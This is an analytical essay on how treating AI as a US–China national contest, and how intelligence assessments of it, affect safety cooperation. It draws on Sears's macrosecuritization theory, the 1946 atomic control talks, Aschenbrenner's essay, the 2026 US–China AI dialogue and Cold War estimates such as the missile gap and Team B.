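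Chinese writers, like American companies, use race talk for domestic purposes. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China must not lose and might even see its leverage over Taiwan weaken. The academic proposes reforming China's innovation system, whose rigid bureaucratic targets hinder creative work. The American threat would be a convenient argument for anyone who already wanted that reform.

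The history of the two countries' plans supports the prophecy argument better than recent rhetoric does. China's 2017 plan followed the American strategies that had worried Chinese writers, and American officials, companies and commissions then cited the plan for years to support their own policies. Each government could quote the other accurately, and the result was a real spiral, although Chinese ambition and ordinary technical progress would have produced some competition anyway.

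The intelligence agencies joined this exchange fairly late and haven't visibly changed its direction. To show that their assessments feed the race, critics would need Chinese documents that cite an assessment as a reason for a decision, or a jump in Chinese effort that followed an alarming assessment and couldn't be explained by a new American model, budget or export rule.

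## Why threats to all humanity get treated as contests between nations

Even if an intelligence warning has led to exceptional measures in Washington and a matching effort in Beijing, critics still have to show that this leaves less room for cooperation on safety. Their best support comes from the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers to humanity and found that great powers often turned them into contests with each other. The record since 1945 supports a weaker claim than critics usually make. Rivals who think in national terms do sometimes cooperate, but mostly on things that require them to give up little.

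### Sears's theory of failure

In his doctoral dissertation, Sears tried to explain why states take extraordinary measures to protect themselves but so rarely to protect humanity. The dissertation is usually dated 2023, but according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended it in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of a threat to humanity's survival and proposes drastic action, but states do too little to reduce the danger. No world government can act for humanity, so the result depends on the great powers. They can treat the danger itself as the enemy and restrain themselves together to protect humanity, or they can each try to protect their own nation by getting ahead of a rival who might use the technology first. Sears argued that macrosecuritization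 succeeds when the great powers agree to put humanity first, and fails when they fear each other more than they fear the danger.

Whether a government treats a threat to all humanity as a shared danger or as a contest between nations depends partly on whether the balance of power is stable and which domestic groups it listens to. It also depends on what leaders believe about the threat, which an intelligence assessment could directly influence.

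Sears looked at ten attempts to present something as a threat to all humanity. He examined three in depth: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In a 2024 summary of the work, Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, counts four of the ten as at least partial successes.

| Danger | Result | What states did |
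|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Failure | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | At least partial success | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Biological weapons | At least partial success | Convention banning them (1972) |
| Ozone hole | At least partial success | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
| Nuclear winter | At least partial success | American and Soviet arms cuts from 1987 |
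| Global warming | Failure | Climate convention (1992), but emissions kept rising |
| Existence of nuclear weapons | Failure | A ban (2017) that no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Declarations and national pledges |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Targets for 2020 that governments mostly missed |
| AI | Failure | No great-power agreement to restrain it |

Uchaev (2024) applies a stricter standard in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, finding that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. That is a good result if the goal was to limit their spread, but not if it was to remove the danger.

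Sears's definition can also make his argument look stronger than it is. He counts a case as a failure only if states did too little about the danger, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. His claim that national framing causes the failures does need evidence, and ten cases can't do much to establish it.

How much countries had to give up explains the table about as well. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no army needed those chemicals to win a war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being. Cutting carbon emissions and protecting habitats are expensive, and governments have mostly failed at both. Protecting habitats has little to do with winning wars, so national rivalry can't fully explain these failures. Rivalry probably matters most for technologies that help win wars, such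 as AI.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

Physicists warned of an atomic arms race before anyone had an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the Manhattan Project, because he thought secrecy would lead to a race after the war. They refused, and agreed to have Bohr's activities looked into in case he leaked to the Russians. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, who was about to retire as secretary of war, also advised President Truman to approach Moscow directly. Stimson feared that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviet leaders more suspicious. Political scientists named this problem the security dilemma a few years later. When Stimson gave this advice, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, two weeks after Hiroshima.

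For a few months, people who wanted to protect humanity as a whole seemed to be winning. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons.

The most original proposal came in a March report by a group of American officials and advisers, among whom the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had the most influence. They doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a government making bombs in its own plants. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous plant, leaving only harmless work to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, the seizure would alarm everyone else and other countries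 would still have the plants on their own territory to fall back on.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had only after the whole system was working. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". This was an unusually clear securitizing move on behalf of humanity, but the plan's terms protected the American monopoly on the bomb.

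Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls, and the great powers would keep their veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, perhaps for years, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to give up the bomb in return for a promise.

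Meanwhile both governments acted as though the talks would fail. The Soviet Union kept working on a bomb. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll. In August Truman signed a law that kept atomic information so secret that even Britain, which had helped build the bomb, lost access. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was useless without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

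Intelligence played a small part in this, and the episode supports the critics. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, which helped the members of Congress who wanted strict secrecy. The news was accurate, and it made sharing any information harder, even with allies.

It is less clear that better framing would have saved the Baruch Plan. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (European Journal of International Relations, January 2026), which builds on Sears's work, describes Truman as only half persuaded that the world needed international control, and Stalin as apparently never having considered it. If that is right about Stalin, Baruch could have offered much better terms and still failed. But nobody can be sure, because no American president made the early, private approach that Bohr and Stimson wanted.

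### How the bomb became permanent

The failure in 1946 doesn't explain why nuclear weapons still exist eighty years later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* offers two reasons, and neither depends entirely on rivalry.

One reason is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still control it easily but don't agree on how dangerous it is. Once they agree, armies, companies and alliances already depend on it. In 1946 many politicians thought of the atomic bomb as a very large bomb. By the time hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles made the danger obvious, both superpowers had built their defence around nuclear weapons.

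The other reason is what the article calls a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect disasters that are rare but enormous. Leaders believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but would lead to a far worse war if deterrence ever failed. Suppose deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. A president who serves for eight years then faces a risk of about 8 percent, which might seem tolerable beside the risk of a conventional war. Over a century the risk is about 63 percent. Most of that risk falls on people who can't vote yet, and each new generation has the same reason to put off the decision.

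Surveys suggest ordinary citizens don't make this calculation consciously. Many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war might well kill them, but few have named it among their country's biggest problems. They considered it a distant danger, unlike unemployment, and thought they could do nothing about it.

Nuclear powers may also have less rational reasons for keeping their weapons. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, makes them unwilling to disarm. Britain and France would be easier to persuade if they didn't see the bomb as part of being a great power. Lewis-Jones also thinks that protecting humanity and protecting the nation often overlap, since a nation can't survive the collapse of civilization.

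*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* cautiously extends the argument to AI. It raises the possibility that keeping AI under control will be a long and untidy job, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and that a solution might not last. The danger would then persist, as it does with nuclear weapons for as long as they exist. Many people instead expect superintelligence to bring a single crossing, after which humanity is either safe or dead. If the danger does persist, the risk could look small enough to accept each year, while companies and armies come to depend more on the technology. Much the same could happen with spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Stopping would cause sudden warming, so in any one year it would be easier to continue.

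The comparison is limited because nuclear weapons have few ordinary uses, while AI earns money and helps doctors, so people would become dependent on it faster and for better reasons. That makes lock-in more likely, but it also means a government could regulate AI without abolishing it, as governments do with aircraft. Critics can still use the comparison to argue that a national contest does the most harm early on, when leaders are still deciding what kind of danger they face.

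### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known argument for treating AI as a national contest. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies could then make years of progress in months and produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage even over nuclear powers. He thought the laboratories guarded their work so badly that China could steal it. He therefore argued that the American government would have to take charge of developing superintelligence, in an effort he calls "the Project".

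This is partly an argument about safety. If the United States is only two months ahead of China when AI starts to improve itself, it would have no time to stop and fix anything, but with a two-year lead it could spend six months making sure the system is under control. Aschenbrenner thinks people can solve the technical problem of control, given that time. He also expects the United States to offer China a deal to share the benefits of AI once it is clear that America will win.

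Armstrong and colleagues' race model partly supports him, since a larger lead makes the leader safer if hostility stays the same. But his deal resembles Baruch's in letting the stronger side keep its advantage until the weaker side has accepted the terms. Stalin responded to Baruch's offer by building a bomb.

Futerman's 2024 critique applies Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay, which mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The essay uses "existential" seven times. By Futerman's reading, only one of these uses clearly refers to the danger that AI itself poses to humanity, while three refer to an existential race with China. The counts are a fair guide to Aschenbrenner's emphasis, though any essay on what Washington should do would mention national security often.

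Futerman mainly argues that the essay helps create the situation it describes. If officials believe that national survival depends on supremacy in AI, they will race whether or not anyone is close behind. They will also find it hard to slow down for safety, because giving up any of their lead will look reckless. The Manhattan Project partly supports his argument. Its scientists started because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on, and only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Momentum alone doesn't explain why the others continued, because the war with Japan gave them another reason.

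Futerman also thinks people could still persuade governments to treat AI as a danger to humanity. AI companies have said publicly that their products might cause human extinction, which oil companies never said about theirs. A moratorium on the largest models would affect far fewer people than deep cuts in carbon emissions. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to hand over a weapon it owned, which was the obstacle to agreement in 1946.

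Some of Futerman's readers doubted that a pause or a politics of common humanity had any chance under a second Trump administration, and thought national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans that AI was dangerous. Futerman replied that even if the safer strategy is unlikely to work, that doesn't make the riskier one a good idea, especially when ordinary regulation is also available. Other readers thought he was wrong to treat the focus on China as a rhetorical choice, because they believed Aschenbrenner sincerely considers China the greater danger.

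Futerman and Aschenbrenner were both wrong, or at least early, about who would pay for AGI. Futerman thought it might be so expensive that only a government project could fund it, and that without national securitization it would come much later. Private companies have since found the money themselves. Aschenbrenner expected that the government would have to take over, but so far it mostly buys what the companies make. To argue for restraint, Futerman now has to address companies that race for profit, and to defend the Project, Aschenbrenner has to explain what a government would add besides security.

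### Whether rivalry explains both the framing and the failure

A government that fears a rival will probably describe new technology in national terms, and it will also be reluctant to cooperate. National language and reluctance to cooperate would then appear together even if the language had no effect. The atomic talks fit this explanation well. American and Soviet leaders distrusted each other over Poland, Iran and Germany before Baruch gave his speech, and different wording would not have made the Soviet Union withdraw its army from Poland.

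Rivalry doesn't always prevent cooperation, however. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear proliferation in 1968 and biological weapons in 1972, while American troops were fighting in Vietnam against an ally of Moscow. One difference from 1946 was that both sides had large nuclear arsenals, and neither could hope to stop the other from having one. Sears includes this in his theory, since a stable balance of power is one of his three conditions, but it means framing depends partly on things no writer or analyst controls.

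This is discouraging for AI today, because the balance between the United States and China is shifting and each believes it could gain or lose a great deal. Changing how an intelligence report describes AI wouldn't alter that. It could still matter to an undecided leader, as Truman seems to have been, but it would matter very little to one like Stalin.

### National measures that protect everyone

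Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state can make everyone safer while protecting itself, which is also an objection to the fourth link. Their best historical example is biological weapons. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and destroy its stocks, without waiting for a treaty. His reasons mostly concerned national interests. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, biological weapons were unreliable in battle, and American research might teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision helped bring about the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and also made people outside the United States safer.

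The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. So even in a case that Sears's summary counts as at least a partial success, the convention didn't restrain one of its two most important signatories. Nixon's decision still looks sensible, because the United States was better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

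Some measures on AI have the same advantage. Besides safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Protecting them from Chinese spies also protects them from criminals and terrorists, and the United States benefits even if China does nothing similar. Futerman also wants the weights protected, but says governments could do this through ordinary politics. They may be able to, though a chief executive who ignores a regulator's security advice might listen to an intelligence officer who explains who is trying to break in.

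Slowing down AI is harder to justify by national self-interest. The United States gave up germ weapons that its generals didn't much want, but many American officials consider a lead in AI extremely valuable. Self-interest can therefore produce safeguards against misuse and theft, but it is unlikely to produce a pause unless leaders come to believe that AI endangers them more than their rival does.

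### Power in humanity's name

Sears proposed "existential security", a policy that puts the survival of humanity first, as an alternative to national security. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether this would safeguard humanity or globalise power. If protecting a nation can justify emergency powers, protecting everyone who will ever live could justify almost anything, and whoever speaks for humanity would get to use those powers.

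This worry arose in practice with the American plan of 1946, which would have given one organisation ownership of every uranium mine and removed the veto on punishing violators. Most of the twelve governments on the UN commission were friendly to the United States, as its vote of ten to none for the plan suggests. Gromyko had many bad reasons for opposing the plan, but he could reasonably suspect that an authority acting for humanity would usually agree with Washington.

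An equivalent for AI might inspect every large data centre and decide who could train the most powerful models. A corrupt or captured agency with those powers would be dangerous, and a government that wanted to leave might be treated as an enemy of mankind. But a secret national project would concentrate power in even fewer hands and give foreigners less chance to object. Hobson and Corry's question is a good reason to limit what any such agency may do and to let others challenge it, but not much of a reason to prefer a national project.

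### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In May 2026, around the time President Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing, both governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI. This is a fairly good test of the critics' claim, because the rivalry was intense and both sides described AI in national terms. If national framing rules out cooperation, the talks should have come to nothing.

eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI on 20 September. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, only an American announcement of plans for an incident line. Within a day, however, both governments had published matching commitments. Xinhua's *China,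 U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

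Security concerns helped bring about the dialogue on AI between the US and China. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, which is closer to safety work than to crisis management. Bessent framed AI in terms of risk, although his administration often talks about it as a race.

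The contest between the United States and China limited what Trump and Xi could agree on. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

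The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new principle. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". He said this had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. These views are compatible because the principle doesn't require either country to build weaker AI. "Involved" could mean a general who studies the evidence for an hour or a lieutenant who presses a button every ten seconds, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the principle will work.

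Rivals can set up safety talks in the middle of a contest, so the strongest version of the fourth link is wrong. A weaker version, that rivalry keeps their agreements shallow, fits the facts better. The two governments have agreed to talk, warn each other and keep people involved in major military decisions, but so far none of this requires either to slow down. Critics would find it harder to blame intelligence assessments for this, because economic officials prepared the talks and no assessment visibly shaped the agreements or their limits.

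The incident channel will be a better test of cooperation than the summits. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model that can break into foreign computer networks. A quick warning would help the Americans protect themselves, but it would also reveal that China had such a model and had handled it badly. American officials would face the same choice about whether to warn China after an accident in California. If either government thinks of the other mainly as the enemy, it will be tempted to wait until it has fixed the problem, and by then the warning may be too late to help.

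## Cold War intelligence estimates that fed or restrained arms races

Outsiders can't read the classified assessments of AI, so critics and defenders of intelligence involvement both argue from partial evidence. The Cold War record is much fuller because the United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet missiles, including the dissents. Historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built and what the United States bought. Alarming estimates made the American build-up easier to justify and probably larger, but they didn't start it. Better intelligence later corrected these estimates and helped make limits on nuclear missiles possible.

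### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of essays and declassified documents, shows how little evidence there was for this "missile gap."

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Soviet air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, and the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers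 in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so it was producing about half as many.

According to Fred Kaplan's history of the period, which the collection reprints in part, analysts gave up the bomber forecast after the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. But they kept the belief behind it, that Moscow wanted a force large enough to destroy America's ability to strike back. In November they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence had essentially taken the number from its bomber forecast and applied it to missiles.

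Soon there was evidence against the estimate. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs, too few for a country about to deploy hundreds. But the CIA had no better estimate to replace the old one, and nobody knew how long to wait before concluding that the predicted missiles didn't exist. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts, which had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, learned that there had been 25 and concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

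The next estimate, issued in February 1960, was lower but still far too high. The table compares its forecasts with the number of launchers American analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had. Kaplan gives the Army and Navy figures in missiles rather than launchers, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others.

| Date | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
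| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 125 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 | 91 |

The main forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies' forecasts also matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest long-term figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low figures were the most accurate, but not necessarily because of better analysis. The head of naval intelligence had worked on nuclear materials during the war and, Kaplan writes, couldn't believe that the Soviets could do what he and his colleagues had done. By August 1960, the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 missiles, and the estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

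### Leaks, secrecy and the 1960 campaign

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, had heard a more alarming version from Thomas Lanphier, his former assistant. Lanphier now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM and stood to sell more of them if the Soviet threat was large. In August 1958 he told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that Dulles's own staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. An interagency committee investigated and found no evidence of this. It suspected that Lanphier's Air Force sources had also counted shorter-range missiles.

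Lanphier was right that six Soviet tests contradicted a forecast of 100 deployed missiles within a year or two. In Convair's experience, a missile needed about 20 tests before it was ready for use. He concluded that the test count was wrong, but over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that the error was in the forecast.

President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. He had asked his staff secretary to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and he knew about the photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. But the flights were secret, so he couldn't use the photographs to answer Symington. John F. Kennedy attacked the administration over the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed him that July on the agencies' differing estimates, so he should have known that the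 figures were uncertain.

Secrecy also misled the experts. The RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked. Its strategists then saw only the Air Force's figures, or even higher ones from the bomber command. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

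The search for the missing missiles also did damage. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Satellites could take such photographs with less risk, and in August 1960 the first successful flight of a CORONA satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing.

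Even so, the agencies took until autumn to agree on a much lower number. In June 1961 the main estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. A memorandum of 6 September, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, called this "probably too high". *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate of 21 September published by the same office, put the number at 10 to 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. The Air Force dissented and said there had already been about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

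### What the estimates caused

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II ICBMs, as well as 41 submarines with room for 656 missiles. The intelligence estimates can't explain all of this buildup. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet missile test and Sputnik led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The test and Sputnik were real achievements that everyone could see, but Khrushchev then added false claims, announcing in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. He hoped to frighten the Americans, and he frightened them more than was in his interest.

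The Air Force would have wanted more weapons in any case, but the high forecasts gave it two arguments for a larger force. Each extra Soviet missile was another target for American bombers to hit and another danger to the bombers on the ground. Some officers at the bomber command went well beyond the official estimates, giving briefings claiming that the Soviets had hidden ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

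Washington's actions after it learned the truth are the best test of how much the estimates mattered. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The build-up also continued after the September estimate, partly because that estimate corrected the picture of current Soviet strength without making the future look much safer. Analysts still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963.

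McNamara gave a similar explanation in a 1967 speech. He said planners had known in 1961 that the Soviet force was small but not how large it would become, so they had prepared for the worst plausible case. With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal. His account strongly supports the critics because he set the force levels, but it was also convenient for him, since the Air Force and Congress had pressed him to buy even more. The estimates probably deserve a real but secondary share of the blame, because they gave official authority to a build-up that many people already wanted.

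The Soviet Union had roughly 1,500 ICBMs by the early 1970s. Soviet leaders built them in reaction to American missiles and to their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, much as China has reacted to American technology and chip controls. They had little reason to react to American forecasts, which were secret.

Correcting the error also had a drawback, because an accurate assessment can calm the country that has it and still frighten its rival. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far ahead. This ended Khrushchev's bluff, but he also learned from it that the Americans knew how weak he was. Many historians count this weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

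### Team B

In the 1970s, outsiders pressed U.S. intelligence agencies for a more pessimistic estimate of the Soviet threat. A board of advisers to President Ford believed the agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, study the same secret evidence the agencies had. According to CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the aim was to find out whether the data could support a more threatening view of Soviet intentions.

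Team B was three groups. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) praises the two that worked on technical questions. The committee found that the membership of the third, a group on Soviet objectives led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, had "predetermined" the outcome. That group's pessimistic conclusions soon leaked to the press. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

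Two other senators on the committee defended the group. Malcolm Wallop pointed out that for ten years the agencies had expected the Soviet build-up to stop sooner than it did. They first doubted that Moscow would match the number of American missiles, and then doubted that it would far exceed that number. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that people studying past errors should naturally choose critics, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have chosen people who had doubted the missile gap.

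The critics were right that the agencies had made mistakes in both directions. But critics who all agree will probably replace one bias with another. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later concluded that virtually all of the group's criticisms were wrong. Team B still has admirers, though. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of its report with an introduction saying that American analysts still make some of the errors it identified.

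Team B's effect on the arms race is hard to measure. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the group had completely reversed the official estimate. Several members later worked for President Reagan, who greatly increased military spending, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had also changed American politics by then.

### Nuclear winter as a question about the Soviet Union

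In 1983 American scientists calculated that after a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill much of the planet. This was one of the ten dangers to humanity that Sears studied. American intelligence agencies assessed it in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (CIA, 1984).

The analysts wanted to know what Soviet leaders thought of the idea, how they were using it as propaganda, and what it might mean for Moscow. The analysts said at the start that they would not judge whether the science was right.

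Much of what the analysts found was useful. Soviet scientists had taken almost all their models and data from the United States. They assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, although the original American study had estimated 100 to 300 million. They admitted errors in private while insisting in public that the effects were certain. The analysts also noticed that scientific exchanges gave Soviet researchers access to American supercomputers, and they considered whether the wind would make the climate worse for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

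The analysts spent several pages on the science of the danger and warned that crops in some areas could suffer badly even if the early calculations were wrong by a factor of ten. But their main conclusions were about Soviet behaviour. They expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy, partly because Soviet leaders saw no change in American policy. If American leaders were also waiting for the other side, neither would change its policy. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, but the analysts didn't pursue the point because American strategy wasn't part of their job.

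Other parts of the government did study the danger. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a 1984 briefing by the Defense Nuclear Agency on "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption of food supplies. The agency also paid for a report by Goure (1985), *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*. Dividing the work this way is fine if someone then combines the answers. But a year-long study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* found that American planners still didn't consider how much smoke a target would produce.

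The analysts may also have underestimated how much the idea could affect Soviet leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power three months after the assessment, later said that models of nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. His account suggests that an adversary can come to fear a danger it uses for propaganda. It doesn't prove the analysts wrong, because they had predicted only that nuclear winter wouldn't change Soviet policy by itself.

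A similar assessment today might be called "The Chinese Approach to Loss of Control". It could examine whether the warning in *Qiushi* was sincere, or whether Chinese scientists were using safety conferences to learn American methods. Those are sensible questions, but a president wouldn't learn from the answers whether an American model could escape its developers' control. Published threat assessments have already treated China's proposals on AI governance in much this way.

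The omission would be more serious for AI. Nuclear winter could only follow a nuclear war, so the Soviet Union was bound to be part of the problem, but a company in California could lose control of an AI model without any foreign state being involved. Intelligence agencies have to be asked to assess a danger that has no enemy behind it, but they can do it, as they did with infectious disease in 2000.

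### Satellites and the arms limits of 1972

Disputes over inspection had blocked nuclear agreements since the 1946 attempt to control atomic energy. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union check on each other without asking permission.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their ICBM launchers for five years, at about 1,050 and 1,600 respectively. A separate treaty limited missile defences. Both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites that took photographs to check compliance, and not to hide forbidden weapons from them. In 1960 the Soviet Union had shot down an American plane for taking similar photographs.

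The agreements covered what satellites could see, so they limited launchers, which are large and stay in one place, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then fitted more warheads to their missiles, and their arsenals kept growing despite the freeze. Satellites could still catch serious cheating. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

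Intelligence made these agreements possible but didn't make the two governments want them. Satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for more than a decade, and both arsenals had grown during most of that time.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In December 2007 the US government published the main conclusions of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. In the first sentence, the analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The agencies had been equally confident in 2005 that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment explained.

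In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study for the CIA, Treverton (2013) explains what had changed. A nearly final draft in June 2007 largely repeated the 2005 judgement. New information then arrived, and the analysts went back over their work. They were also trying to avoid another failure like the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which had supported the case for war by reporting weapons of mass destruction that didn't exist. They now explained what they meant by words such as "probably" and required the collecting agencies to review their sources.

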